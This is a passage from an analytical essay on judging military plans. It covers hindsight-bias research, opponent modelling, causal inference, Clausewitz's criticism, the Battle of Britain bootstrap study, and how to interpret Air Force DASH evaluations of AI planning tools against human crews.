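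One group estimated the probability of four possible endings without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups each read the same passage with a different ending attached, then estimated the same probabilities. Among the English-speaking students, those who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, the average was 21 percent among those who read no ending and 38 percent among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. In every one, naming an ending made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

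The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." Hebrew-speaking students who read that the British won rated that sentence's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among those who read no ending.

Fischhoff then asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The reported ending still gained an average of 9.2 points. A further 94 students guessed how people who did not know the ending had answered, and the reported ending gained 8.7 points. An officer reviewing someone else's plan faces a very similar task to this last one.

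The replications of this work conflict. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all the comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. The size of the effect in Fischhoff's original format is therefore uncertain, but there is other evidence for hindsight bias in general. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies found it in many settings, including medical diagnosis and court judgments.

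Even a modest shift in a reviewer's probability estimate can reverse the verdict on a plan. The road assault was the better choice for the brigade as long as the probability of explosive charges on the bridge was below one in three. Suppose a reviewer would have estimated 25 percent on Wednesday night, scoring the assault at 62.5 and the upstream crossing at 57.5. On Thursday the bridge blows up. If the reviewer then thinks the staff should have estimated 36 percent, the scores become 54.8 and 56.4, and the reviewer sincerely concludes that the staff chose the wrong plan on the evidence it had. Outcome bias can then make the judgment even harsher.

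### An enemy who chooses

A plan's odds of success are hard to know. Against an intelligent enemy, it is doubtful that they even exist, because he chooses where to position his forces partly based on what he expects the attacker to do.

A small game shows why. An attacker can take a northern or a southern route, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. Neither knows the other's choice. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

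| | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 20% | 80% |
| Attack south | 80% | 20% |

Someone who asks how good the northern plan is can only answer that it is worth 80 percent if the defender is in the south and 20 percent if he is in the north. The route has no value of its own. If the defender guards the north with probability g, a northern attack succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6g and a southern one with probability 0.2 + 0.6g. An attacker who tosses a coin between them succeeds with probability:

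0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6g) + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.6g) = 0.5

The g cancels out, so an attacker who mixes evenly has a 50 percent chance of success whatever the defender does. The defender can exploit any other mixture. If the attacker goes north 70 percent of the time, and the defender notices and always guards the north, the attack will succeed only 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38 percent of the time. The defender can likewise hold any attacker to 50 percent by tossing a coin to choose which route to guard.

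Now suppose the attacker tosses the coin, goes north, meets the guard and loses. A reviewer can learn from the defeat where the guard was that night, but the defeat is no evidence that the staff should have gone south. When the staff decided, a southern attack was worth exactly as much as a northern one, and a staff that always chose by a fixed rule would soon have been easy to stop.

The attacker's safest mixture is still half and half when one route is plainly better. Suppose the north has a good road that makes an attack there ten points more likely to succeed than one in the south, whether or not the route is guarded. A northern attack then succeeds 90 percent of the time if the route is unguarded and 30 percent if it is guarded. Choosing each route half the time guarantees the attacker 55 percent. The defender responds to the good road by guarding it more often, about 58 percent of the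 time, and this cancels its advantage. An evaluator who graded plans on the terrain alone would always choose the north, but an attacker who did so would find the guard there and succeed only 30 percent of the time.

A plan that relies on surprise also becomes less effective when it is repeated. Suppose an attacker goes north because no one has done so before, and finds the road empty. The plan had an 80 percent chance of success that day. If a researcher then had the army repeat it 388 times to measure its success rate, and the defender moved his guard after the third attack, the measured rate would be about 20 percent. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different expectations on the defender's part. In the formula for plan quality, the probability of each situation depends partly on what the enemy expects, which depends on the attacker's own habits.

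Real staffs usually know something about where the enemy is, and with good reconnaissance they can do better than a coin toss. The game still shows that a plan's score means little without an account of how the opponent chose his reply.

*AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test plan-writing software. It contains 150 synthetic scenarios generated from five templates, including maritime interdiction, suppression of air defences and humanitarian evacuation. In each scenario, the planning side, Blue, has a fixed plan, and an opponent, Red, samples several possible responses and uses the best. Every plan gets a quality score that rewards effectiveness and subtracts cost and risk. Blue's advantage depends on the difference between its score and Red's, with 0.5 meaning the scores are equal.

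| Responses Red samples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's advantage | .518 | .503 | .492 | .486 | .480 |
| Quality of Red's chosen response | .163 | .221 | .265 | .288 | .313 |

With the same plans, Blue scores higher than Red on average when Red samples one or two responses, and lower when Red samples four or more. A planner would therefore look better or worse than its opponent depending on how many responses the opponent sampled in the test.

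The fall is expected, because the best of 16 samples will usually score higher than a single one, and the formula subtracts Red's score from a Blue score that stays the same. Because of this subtraction, a given Red response lowers the advantage of every Blue plan equally, so it can never make one Blue plan better than another. In the two-route game, by contrast, the position of the guard decides which plan is better. AdvPlan-Bench therefore shows that a score depends on how hard the opponent searches, but not whether the opponent has found a weakness in a particular plan. Kapanova and colleagues write that the benchmark "provides no evidence about real-world decision quality" and should not be used for real planning.

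### When a result is good evidence

Baron and Hershey show that people overuse outcomes when judging decisions, but they also explain when using them is reasonable, such as when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. A commission that knows only that a space shuttle crashed can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly, because bad decisions lead to accidents more often than good ones do. The outcome matters even more when the people under review have a motive to hide what they knew. If a staff writes the only account of its own planning, the loss of a bridge may be the one fact in the file that the staff could not alter.

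Outcomes are also useful when they come from a series of similar decisions, just as someone can learn about an unfamiliar deck of cards by drawing from it. Fischhoff accepts that a judge who had seen four struggles nearly identical to the Gurkha war, two of them won by the Gurkhas, could properly raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory above 50 percent after hearing of another. An army that has attacked across rivers many times in one war can learn something about river crossings in this way, although less than it would about cards, because the enemy is learning too.

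A failure is most informative when it follows from a flaw the staff could have seen beforehand. For example, the road assault might fail because a culvert on the approach collapses under the first tank, which weighs 60 tonnes, when a report the staff already had gave the culvert a limit of 40. If a careful staff's plan would fail this way once in 100 operations and a careless staff's plan once in five, a reviewer who began with even odds would now put them at 20 to 1 that the staff was careless, a probability of about 95 percent. In the earlier example, news of the defeat alone raised the probability of an ordinary plan only from 50 to 56 percent.

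Nearly all of that evidence comes from the reason for the failure. The reviewer could have found the mistake on Wednesday night by comparing two numbers, and the plan would have been just as careless if the culvert had happened to hold. The battle was useful because it led someone to check. If the assault had failed because a lost enemy battalion stumbled onto the road that morning, the same defeat would have been almost no evidence about the staff.

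Hindsight bias makes a plan's flaws look more visible than they were. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, as saying that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear" but that beforehand it is obscure and has conflicting meanings. A line about lorries near the bridge in a 60-page intelligence summary will seem like an obvious warning once the bridge is gone. The American division's overoptimistic forecasts in the summer exercise of 1991 are better evidence, because observers recorded what the staff thought as it planned.

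Telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might work. Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing a bad decision from the decision maker's point of view. An army could go further by giving the complete file, as it stood on Wednesday night, to officers who have not heard what happened and asking them to list the plan's weakest points. If several of them pick out the culvert, that flaw was visible at the time, but the staff probably deserves less blame over the lorries if nobody mentions them.

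The same officers could also review plans that worked. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. A careless plan that succeeds is therefore likely to go unexamined, and the planners may use it again. Mixing successes and failures in the files would also keep the reviewers from guessing the result.

Even finding a real flaw shows only that the plan was worse than the same plan with the flaw corrected. The commander's other choice was the upstream crossing, which may have had its own flaws that no battle exposed.

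## Can we find out what another plan would have done?

A reviewer who says that the brigade should have crossed upstream is making a claim about a battle that never took place. Statisticians have a notation for such claims. Let Y(a) be the result if the brigade uses plan a, the road assault. Let Y(b) be the result if the same brigade uses plan b, the upstream crossing, on the same morning against the same enemy. The effect of choosing a over b is:

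Y(a) − Y(b)

Suppose 60 soldiers die taking the bridge by assault, when only 20 would have died taking it by the crossing. Choosing the assault then led to 40 more deaths. The army can count the 60 deaths but not the 20, because the soldiers who would have been in the boats went up the road instead.

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of his examples, a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course, and nobody can learn what that child would have scored after the standard one. Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to an alternative. The road assault led to 40 more deaths than the crossing would have, but it may have led to a hundred fewer than the same assault without artillery. Nobody can examine a reviewer's claim that the assault was a mistake until the reviewer says what the brigade should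 have done instead.

Even if someone could know the results of both plans, they would learn only which one was better in the situation that occurred. That might not be the plan the staff should have chosen on Wednesday night.

### How medicine gets round the problem

Laboratory scientists often assume that things stay the same. If I flick the switch in a dark room and the light comes on, I am confident that the room would have stayed dark without me. As Holland points out, this relies on assumptions I can't test, such as that the light wasn't about to come on anyway. Trying one treatment after another on the same object also requires that the first trial leaves it unchanged. That is plausible for a lamp, but an enemy company that the brigade attacks on Thursday will be smaller and more alert on Friday.

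Medical researchers also cannot see how the same patient would have fared under a different treatment, so they estimate an average effect across many patients. In a randomised trial, they choose at random which patients get the new drug. Because the choice does not depend on how ill anyone is, the two groups should have similar prospects, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows. The average result in each group then estimates what the average would have been if every patient had received that treatment, and the difference between the two averages estimates the drug's average effect.

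Randomized trials work badly for war plans. They need many similar cases, and although doctors can find a thousand patients with much the same illness, no army has a thousand similar bridges to seize. No commander would choose a plan at random. An enemy also adapts to the plan he expects, which a tumour can't do.

The average might not help the commander much anyway. Suppose crossing upstream saves 100 lives at half of all rivers and loses 80 at the other half. The average saving is 10 lives, which is not the effect at any river. Holland warns that when effects vary this much, the average may be irrelevant to a particular case, however carefully researchers estimate it.

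### Why bold plans can have bad records

Without a lottery, an analyst might look up how often bold and cautious plans worked in past wars. But commanders have reasons for the plans they choose, and those reasons also affect the result. Imagine 200 brigades, half of them in a strong position and half in a weak one:

| Position | Success with a cautious plan | Success with a bold plan | Brigades that choose a bold plan |
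|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 80% | 20 of 100 |
| Weak | 20% | 30% | 80 of 100 |

A bold plan raises any brigade's chance of success by ten percentage points, but most of the commanders who choose one are already in a weak position. Of the 100 bold plans, 40 succeed, 16 from a strong position and 24 from a weak one. Of the 100 cautious plans, 60 succeed, 56 from a strong position and 4 from a weak one. Bold plans therefore look 20 points worse than cautious ones in the record.

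Holland's general formula says that when the effect is the same for everyone, the difference in the records equals the true effect plus the difference there would have been if both groups had used the same plan. With cautious plans, the brigades that chose bold plans would have succeeded 30 percent of the time, and the others succeeded 60 percent of the time. The true effect is 10 points, so the records differ by 10 + (30 − 60) = −20 points.

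An analyst who knows which brigades were weak can compare brigades of similar strength and recover the ten points. But commanders also act on things nobody writes down, such as a suspicion that the opposing general is slow or that one of their own battalions is close to breaking. The error can also run the other way, making bold plans look better than they are, if the commanders with the best troops are the ones who dare to attack.

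Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found a rare way round this problem in records of the Vietnam War. Armed forces may bomb places where an insurgency is already growing, so bombed villages could do worse than others even if the bombs made no difference. But an American computer program combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score from 1 to 5, then rounded it to a whole number before printing it. Hamlets that scored 2.49 and 2.51 were nearly identical, but their printed scores were 2 and 3. Air planners used the printed score when they allocated missions, and aircraft were significantly more likely to bomb hamlets just below a cutoff than those just above it. Among hamlets near a cutoff, the rounding therefore made some more likely to be bombed than others almost at random.

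Comparing these hamlets, Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no strikes to the average amount of bombing raised the probability of a Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village by 27 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 38 percent. They found no effect in a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody distributed them, which suggests the bombing was responsible.

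This is strong evidence about a tactic that the air force repeated thousands of times, in places where the decision could have gone either way. The finding may not hold in other wars. Dell and Querubin cite Lyall's study of shelling in Chechnya, which found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in shelled villages. And nobody can use the method on the plan for a single operation, because it has no cutoff and no neighbouring cases.

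### Clausewitz on testing the means

Historians mostly have to argue about single cases. Clausewitz describes how to do this in his chapter on criticism in *On War* (Book Two, Chapter Five). The critic has to establish doubtful facts, trace effects to their causes, and test the means that the commander used, which involves comparing them with all the other means available, including any that nobody thought of at the time. He can't fairly condemn what a commander did until he can point to something better and show why it was better. Clausewitz complains that military writers usually name their preferred alternative without showing why it was better, so the argument never ends.

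Clausewitz applies the method to Napoleon's siege of Mantua, a fortress in northern Italy. In July 1796 an Austrian army of 50,000 under Wurmser advanced in separate columns to relieve the fortress. Napoleon abandoned the siege, marched his whole force against the columns and beat them one after another. Clausewitz writes that he had heard nothing but admiration for this.

He begins by asking what the victories did for the campaign's aim at that point, which was to take Mantua. Napoleon had to give up his siege guns when he marched off, and he couldn't replace them that year. The town had been about to fall, but it held out for another six months under a blockade.

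Clausewitz then suggests an alternative, that Napoleon could have stayed where he was, behind a ring of fortifications facing outwards against the relieving army. Commanders had often done this successfully under Louis XIV, but a century later the technique was so unfashionable that no critic had mentioned it.

He then considers whether it would have worked. He thinks Napoleon, with 40,000 of the best infantry in the world behind strong defences, would have had so little to fear that Wurmser would probably not have attacked.

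Finally, Clausewitz supposes that he is wrong about this and that staying was riskier than marching out. In that case, Napoleon had to choose between a more certain victory that did little to bring down Mantua and a less certain one that would have been far more decisive. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose taking Mantua at once was worth 100, a victory in the field was worth 40, and failure at either was worth nothing. If the field victory was 90 percent certain, marching out was worth 36, and staying was better if it had more than a 36 percent chance of success. He thinks a bold commander who saw the whole case would have stayed.

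The argument is good because it still holds after conceding a point to the other side. Its weak point is its estimate of the chance that the defences would have held, which relies on older sieges and a guess about what Wurmser would have done. Clausewitz recognises this, and says only that the option deserved consideration. He is less careful about February 1814, when Napoleon beat Blücher's army and then turned to attack Schwarzenberg's. Clausewitz is convinced that if Napoleon had pursued Blücher to the Rhine, the Allies would have retreated across it instead of marching on Paris. He gives four reasons, one of which is that Schwarzenberg's staff was weak and irresolute. The reasons are plausible, but it is hard to think of a fact that could prove him wrong.

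Clausewitz also argues that a critic judging a commander should try to set aside everything the commander didn't know, above all the result. He doubts that anyone can do this completely, and the experiments on hindsight support his doubt. But he thinks the result may settle questions that analysis can't.

Clausewitz's example is the invasion of Russia in 1812. Its success depended on whether the Tsar would make peace once Napoleon had taken Moscow. Beaten rulers had made peace in 1805, 1807 and 1809, but this time the Tsar refused, so Napoleon had to retreat. No analysis could have established beforehand what the Tsar would decide. Clausewitz concludes that Napoleon read his opponents correctly three times and wrongly once, and admits that "in both cases we judge by the result." He rejects both the view that 1812 proved the earlier campaigns reckless and the view that the invasion deserved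 to succeed and was merely unlucky.

That is fair if it means only that one forecast was wrong. But if Napoleon had thought each ruler about 70 percent likely to make peace, he should have expected about three out of four to do so.

### Refighting the Battle of Britain

In the summer of 1940, the German air force tried to win control of the skies over southern England, which both sides regarded as necessary for an invasion. In early September it switched its main target from the Royal Air Force's airfields to London. Many historians call this a crucial mistake. Fagan, Horwood and colleagues (2020) tried to quantify its effect in *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain*.

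Fagan and colleagues used a statistical technique called bootstrapping. It is like writing the losses for each day of the battle on a card and drawing cards from a bag. Each time you draw a card, you note the losses and put it back, until you have enough days for a whole campaign. Some days will come up three times and others not at all. A computer repeated this 10,000 times, which gave a range of ways the battle might have gone. To test a different German plan, the researchers made some kinds of day more likely to be drawn.

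They also needed a rule for deciding who won. For each imaginary campaign they tracked the strength of the British fighter force:

pilots on day t = 1,259 + (0.85 × 11 × t) − pilots lost so far

The force started with 1,259 pilots and gained 11 a day. Each new pilot counted as 0.85 of an experienced one, because novices were more likely to be lost. Germany won if the pilot total stayed below a threshold for about ten days at the right time before a date when the tides suited an invasion.

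Nobody knows what the threshold should be, so Fagan and colleagues worked backwards from the views of three imaginary historians, who put Britain's chance of winning the real battle at 50, 84 and 97.7 percent. They found that thresholds of 1,437.5, 1,383 and 1,328.5 pilots, respectively, produce these probabilities for the battle as fought. They then applied the same thresholds to five alternative campaigns. The table gives Britain's chance of winning each one, in percent.

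| German campaign | Coin-toss historian | 84% historian | 97.7% historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fought | 50 | 84 | 97.7 |
| No switch to London | 9.1 | 31.2 | 63.7 |
| Start three weeks earlier | 0.3 | 3.8 | 18.0 |
| Early start and no switch | 0.1 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| More attacks on airfields, none on London | 1.1 | 9.0 | 33.6 |
| Early start, more attacks on airfields, none on London | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.4 |

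All three historians have to lower their estimates of Britain's chances in every alternative, so if they accept the method, they must agree that the switch to London helped Britain. Their estimates of how likely Britain was to win without the switch still range from 9 to 64 percent.

However, the method requires strong assumptions. The campaign without the switch extends a 14-day phase of the battle to 44 days, so each of those days is used about three times on average. The campaign with more attacks on airfields has 43 days of such attacks, drawn from the 16 that happened. Fagan and colleagues must assume that the days are independent and that the fighting would have continued in the same way. But as losses mounted, the British might have withdrawn their fighters north of the Thames, or brought in more of the many fighters stationed elsewhere in the country. Fagan and colleagues say that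 they cannot know how Britain would have responded. The technique also cannot produce any kind of day that did not occur in 1940.

The rule for victory also ignores German losses. A reader commenting in Legion Magazine objected that Germany was losing aircraft and aircrew faster than Britain. This is a serious problem for the longer phases of heavy fighting, because the simulated German air force can repeat its hardest days indefinitely without running short of crews.

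An earlier start would have required even more of history to be different. The French were still fighting for most of June, and the German air force had lost 1,428 aircraft, about half its operational strength, in the campaign against them. Fagan and colleagues call this a problem of cotenability, a term they take from Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Cotenability means that the imagined change is compatible with everything else the argument leaves in place. They conclude that Germany had no realistic opportunity to start earlier, so the alternatives that look worst for Britain are also ones Germany could hardly have chosen.

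Fagan and colleagues include a deliberate misuse of the technique as a warning. They replaced the weather of 1940 with more typical weather, and the coin-toss historian's probability of a British victory rose from 50 to 58 percent. The increase is probably spurious, because clear days were more common in some phases of the battle than in others, so changing the weather also changed the mix of phases. The example of the bold and cautious brigades has the same problem. Nothing in the output revealed the mistake.

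### Giving many staffs the same problem

An army can create comparable cases by giving the same problem to several staffs at once. Jensen and Brehmer (2005), in *Sensemaking in the Fog of War*, describe such an exercise at the Swedish National Defence College. They divided 99 army captains into 16 teams and gave each team six hours to write part of a brigade's order for an attack on an enemy division that had landed at Stockholm and a port to the south. Eight randomly selected teams knew where every enemy unit was, while the other eight had the information a staff would normally have.

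This provides two of the things that war lacks, repetition and random assignment. If the well-informed teams write better plans on average, the information is probably the reason. But the lottery assigned only the information, and the teams wrote their own plans. If the teams that chose to attack along the coast had done best, it might have been because the most skilled captains preferred that route.

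The exercise also ended when the teams handed in their orders. Experts rated the plans, but no one carried them out, so the researchers observed neither Y. Jensen and Brehmer report that the ratings were related to how well the teams had worked out what the situation required of them. That finding comes from eight of the 16 teams, the two with the best plans and the two with the worst in each group. Leaving out the middle teams tends to make a relationship look stronger than it is. Jensen also graded the teams' work herself from the videos.

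Other exercises let the teams fight. For *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams* (2003), Australian defence researchers at DSTO gave teams 20 minutes to plan before each session of Janus, a computer wargame, then looked for a relationship between how the teams planned and how well they did in the game. Every plan gets a result this way, but the result depends on how the computer model represents combat.

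To estimate the effect of a plan, an army would have to assign the plans themselves by lottery. Half the teams would receive the road assault and half the upstream crossing, and each would face a live opponent who didn't know which was coming. With enough teams, the difference between the two groups' average results would be a fair estimate of Y(a) − Y(b). If the plans' success rates were as close as 60 and 50 percent, the army would need hundreds of teams for each plan.

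Such an experiment would only show how the plans compare in an exercise. The participants aren't afraid of drowning, and the enemy is usually played by a colleague who took the same courses. Teams may also carry out a plan less well if they preferred the other one. These artificial conditions would distort the comparison less if they affected both plans equally, but they probably don't. Cold and fear affect a night crossing by boat much more than they affect a tank attack, so an exercise would tend to make the crossing look better than it is.

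### How far can historians agree?

Historians have one advantage over a staff because they can often read the enemy's papers after the war. The defenders' records may show whether engineers had put charges on the bridge, where the reserve was on Wednesday night, and how many sentries were watching the river upstream. A historian who has argued that the enemy would have slaughtered the infantry in their boats must reconsider if the records show that stretch of the bank was empty.

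Historians can learn less from the records about what the enemy would have done next. To know whether the crossing would have taken the bridge, a historian has to know how the defenders would have responded to an attack from behind, but their commander never had to order a response. He can say afterwards what he would have done, but by then he knows how the battle ended and has a reputation to protect.

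Clausewitz says that criticism is easy when cause and effect are close together and gets harder the further the critic follows the consequences. In 1797 Napoleon advanced over the Alps into Austria. Clausewitz thinks this was right, judged by what Napoleon's own army could achieve. The government in Paris knew that the French armies on the Rhine couldn't move for another six weeks, so from its point of view the advance was extremely hazardous. But the Austrians had no reserves in front of Vienna, so the advance threatened their capital and gave them a reason to make peace. The verdict changes twice as the critic takes more into account, and each time it depends on more guesses about what other people would have done. Historians are therefore much more likely to agree on whether an army's boats would have landed unseen than on whether the crossing would have shortened the war.

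Historians who disagree about what another plan would have done can still make progress if each of them names the alternative, says what else would have had to be different, and says what evidence would change their mind. For example, two historians who disagree about a crossing may find that they agree about the landing and differ only over how fast the enemy's reserve would have arrived. They can then look for the reserve's fuel records.

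Sometimes a rough answer is enough. If 60 people died in the assault, and historians' estimates of the deaths in a successful crossing range from 15 to 45, they can agree that such a crossing would have led to fewer deaths, even if they disagree on how many. If their estimates range from 15 to 90, they can't agree on whether it would have led to fewer deaths.

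## What do validity checks and speed show?

A staff has to choose a plan before the battle, so it starts by asking whether each plan could work at all, which is easier to answer than which plan is best. The brigade's staff has already asked whether its courses of action are suitable, feasible and acceptable. US planning doctrine also requires them to be distinguishable and complete.

| Test | What it requires | At the bridge |
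|---|---|---|
| Suitable | The course accomplishes the mission within the commander's guidance | A raid that blows up the bridge fails, because the division has to drive over it |
| Feasible | The force has the time, space, troops and supplies | The upstream crossing needs enough boats and enough hours of darkness |
| Acceptable | The gain justifies the cost and risk | The road assault may cost too many lives for the hours it saves |
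| Distinguishable | The course differs significantly from the others | The same road assault an hour later is not a second course |
| Complete | The course covers who does what, when, where, how and why | A crossing plan that ends on the far bank leaves out the attack on the bridge |

Feasibility depends most on arithmetic. Suppose 600 infantry have to cross the river in 20 boats that hold ten soldiers each, which takes three lifts. If a round trip takes 40 minutes, the last boats land 100 minutes after the first ones leave. The infantry then walk six kilometres to the bridge, which takes three hours at two kilometres an hour. If the first boats leave at 1:00 in the morning, the force arrives at 5:40, after first light at 5:00. At three kilometres an hour, it would arrive at 4:40, in the dark. Anyone can check these sums, but the staff can only estimate how fast tired soldiers will walk along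 an unfamiliar riverbank at night.

A program can check part of a plan's completeness, such as whether every battalion has a task, a time and a place. It is harder to check whether the plan deals with the enemy's most important reactions. According to Fallesen, the division left nine of its 23 courses of action incompletely specified in the summer 1991 exercise. It most often left out the enemy's reaction and whether the course would accomplish the mission, which are the parts that take the most judgement.

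Acceptability is almost entirely a judgement, since it depends on how the commander weighs lives against time. Suitability can also be a judgement, and a strict screen for it can reject the best plan. A staff that reads the dawn deadline literally must reject the upstream crossing, which will probably be some hours late, even if it has the higher expected value.

Distinguishability is a property of a set of plans, so the late road assault fails the test only because the original assault is also being considered. Fallesen notes that when staffs produce the three courses of action their instructors want, people sometimes call these plans the "best", the "look-alike" and the "throw-away".

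A plan that passes all five tests qualifies for comparison with other plans, but the tests do not rank it. If the division will accept a late capture, both of the brigade's courses of action pass, whether their expected values are 66 and 58 or 45 and 55. The inferior late assault might also pass if nobody had thought of the original.

### DASH-2 and "on par with human performance"

The best-known figures on AI planning are mostly pass rates of this kind. Several come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments that began in 2025. In each experiment, companies spend about two weeks writing software for some part of air battle management, and military crews try it in simulated combat.

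DASH-2, in July 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets, which is only a small part of writing a plan. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports a smaller comparison from Major General Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments. Human crews produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. But Claude said that not all of the AI's options were completely viable, and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The errors were subtle. In an example he gave in *Air Force AI Targeting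 Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* (The War Zone), the software chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

Henley nevertheless describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Colonel Ohlund, who directs the team, explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the software's error rates were commensurate with human error. The phrase therefore means that the software and people made mistakes about equally often, not that the software's options were mostly right or as good as the ones people chose.

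Neither Henley nor Ohlund gives the human error rate, so both sides could have been wrong one time in 20 or one time in three. The only rate they give is for one company's tool, whose recommendations were viable and valid about 70 percent of the time. An error rate also gives an option that wastes a missile the same weight as one that loses an aircraft.

Ohlund added that one change to that company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. If so, a single fault caused more than two thirds of the tool's invalid recommendations. The developers can fix that fault, but it also shows why thousands of options offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose a crew proposes three options, each with a 70 percent chance of being valid, and its errors are independent. All three will be invalid only about 3 percent of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). But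 a program that doesn't account for cloud will make the same mistake in every infrared option, however many it generates.

### DASH-3 and the 97 percent

DASH-3, which began in September 2025, came closer to planning. Its problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Six companies and one military team built tools that generated whole courses of action. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them scored the 97 percent that Henley reports. Human crews typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid.

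To interpret these percentages, a reader needs to know who rated the options, what rule they used, how many options they rated, and whether they knew which ones came from a machine. The Air Force's account of DASH-3 includes none of this information. Ohlund did not provide it in interviews for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense) or *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* (SIGNAL Media).

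The rule matters because raters can be strict or lenient. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) takes "viable and tactically valid" to mean essentially that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. That is plausible, since Ohlund says the tools considered fuel, timing, routes and risk. On this reading, the score mostly measures feasibility, and a computer with every fuel figure in memory should do well. But suppose a crew proposes a sound strike and forgets to assign a refuelling aircraft. One rater might call the option invalid, while another might pass it because any competent squadron would notice and fix the omission. If the crews made many such slips, the choice of rule could account for much of the gap.

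Chance would probably not explain the whole gap between the tool's and the crews' pass rates, even with samples this small. If the raters passed 29 of 30 machine options, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the tool's true pass rate would run from 83 to 99 percent. If they passed 12 of 25 human options, the crews' interval would run from 30 to 67 percent. However, the options may not be independent. If they all came from a handful of problems, a crew that misunderstood one problem could fail on every option it proposed for that problem.

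A bigger problem is that the 97 percent is the best tool's score. If seven tools all had a true rate of 80 percent and raters scored 30 options from each, the highest score would average close to 90 percent by chance. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores or the best crew's score, so the comparison is between the best tool and what appears to be the typical human result.

We don't know whether the raters knew which options came from a machine. If they did, they might have favoured those options or judged them more harshly. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that in a May 2026 follow-up called MASH, which combined several tools, airmen and Space Force personnel acted as "expert evaluators" while the developers sat directly behind them. This arrangement is good for improving software, but it is a poor way to get an impartial score. An older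 test of a planning program called CADET shows that better methods are practical. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes how researchers gave human and machine products the same visual style and assigned them to nine officers at random.

Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The company behind the 97 percent reworked every spreadsheet and translated all the narrative material so that its software could use them. The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress by giving them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems. Most participants knew air operations but also had to deal with space, cyber and naval forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing material of about 20 pages, and people forgot some of it under pressure.

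These conditions make 48 percent a poor estimate of how well an experienced staff does on familiar work. They are fair in some respects, because real crews get tired and face problems outside their training. A tool that remembers everything in the briefing would help them. But someone has to prepare the data in a war too, and neither the 19 minutes nor the one minute includes the time the company spent preparing it.

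Weather is a further complication because Claude's example of a bad option in DASH-2 involved cloud, and the DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather. Staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the experiment, told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus, while Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary one. It is unclear whether choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day would have counted as an error in DASH-3.

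One of the operators, Lieutenant Nguyen, called some of the machine's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She may have been using a different tool from the one that scored 97 percent, but both figures could be true of the same tool. The 97 percent is the share of options that passed, while her 80 percent is a rough impression of how finished an option was. A viable plan can still need an experienced officer to complete it. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan.

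DASH-3 is reasonable evidence that at least one tool, given carefully prepared data, could produce options that met its raters' requirements much faster and more often than crews under pressure. Newer tools will probably do better, but pass rates become less useful for comparing tools as they approach 100 percent, and they don't measure which of two passing options is better. Ohlund seems to be moving toward harder problems. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an account of a later DASH experiment, Ohlund says the team wants operators to weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer".

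### The Army's viable plans of 1992

Human staffs scored poorly long before DASH. Fallesen writes that 76 percent of staffs did not develop viable plans, citing figures that the Center for Army Lessons Learned compiled in 1992 from about 20 division and corps staff exercises. The 24 percent of staffs that did may not be comparable with the 48 percent for crews in 2025 or the 97 percent for the best machine.

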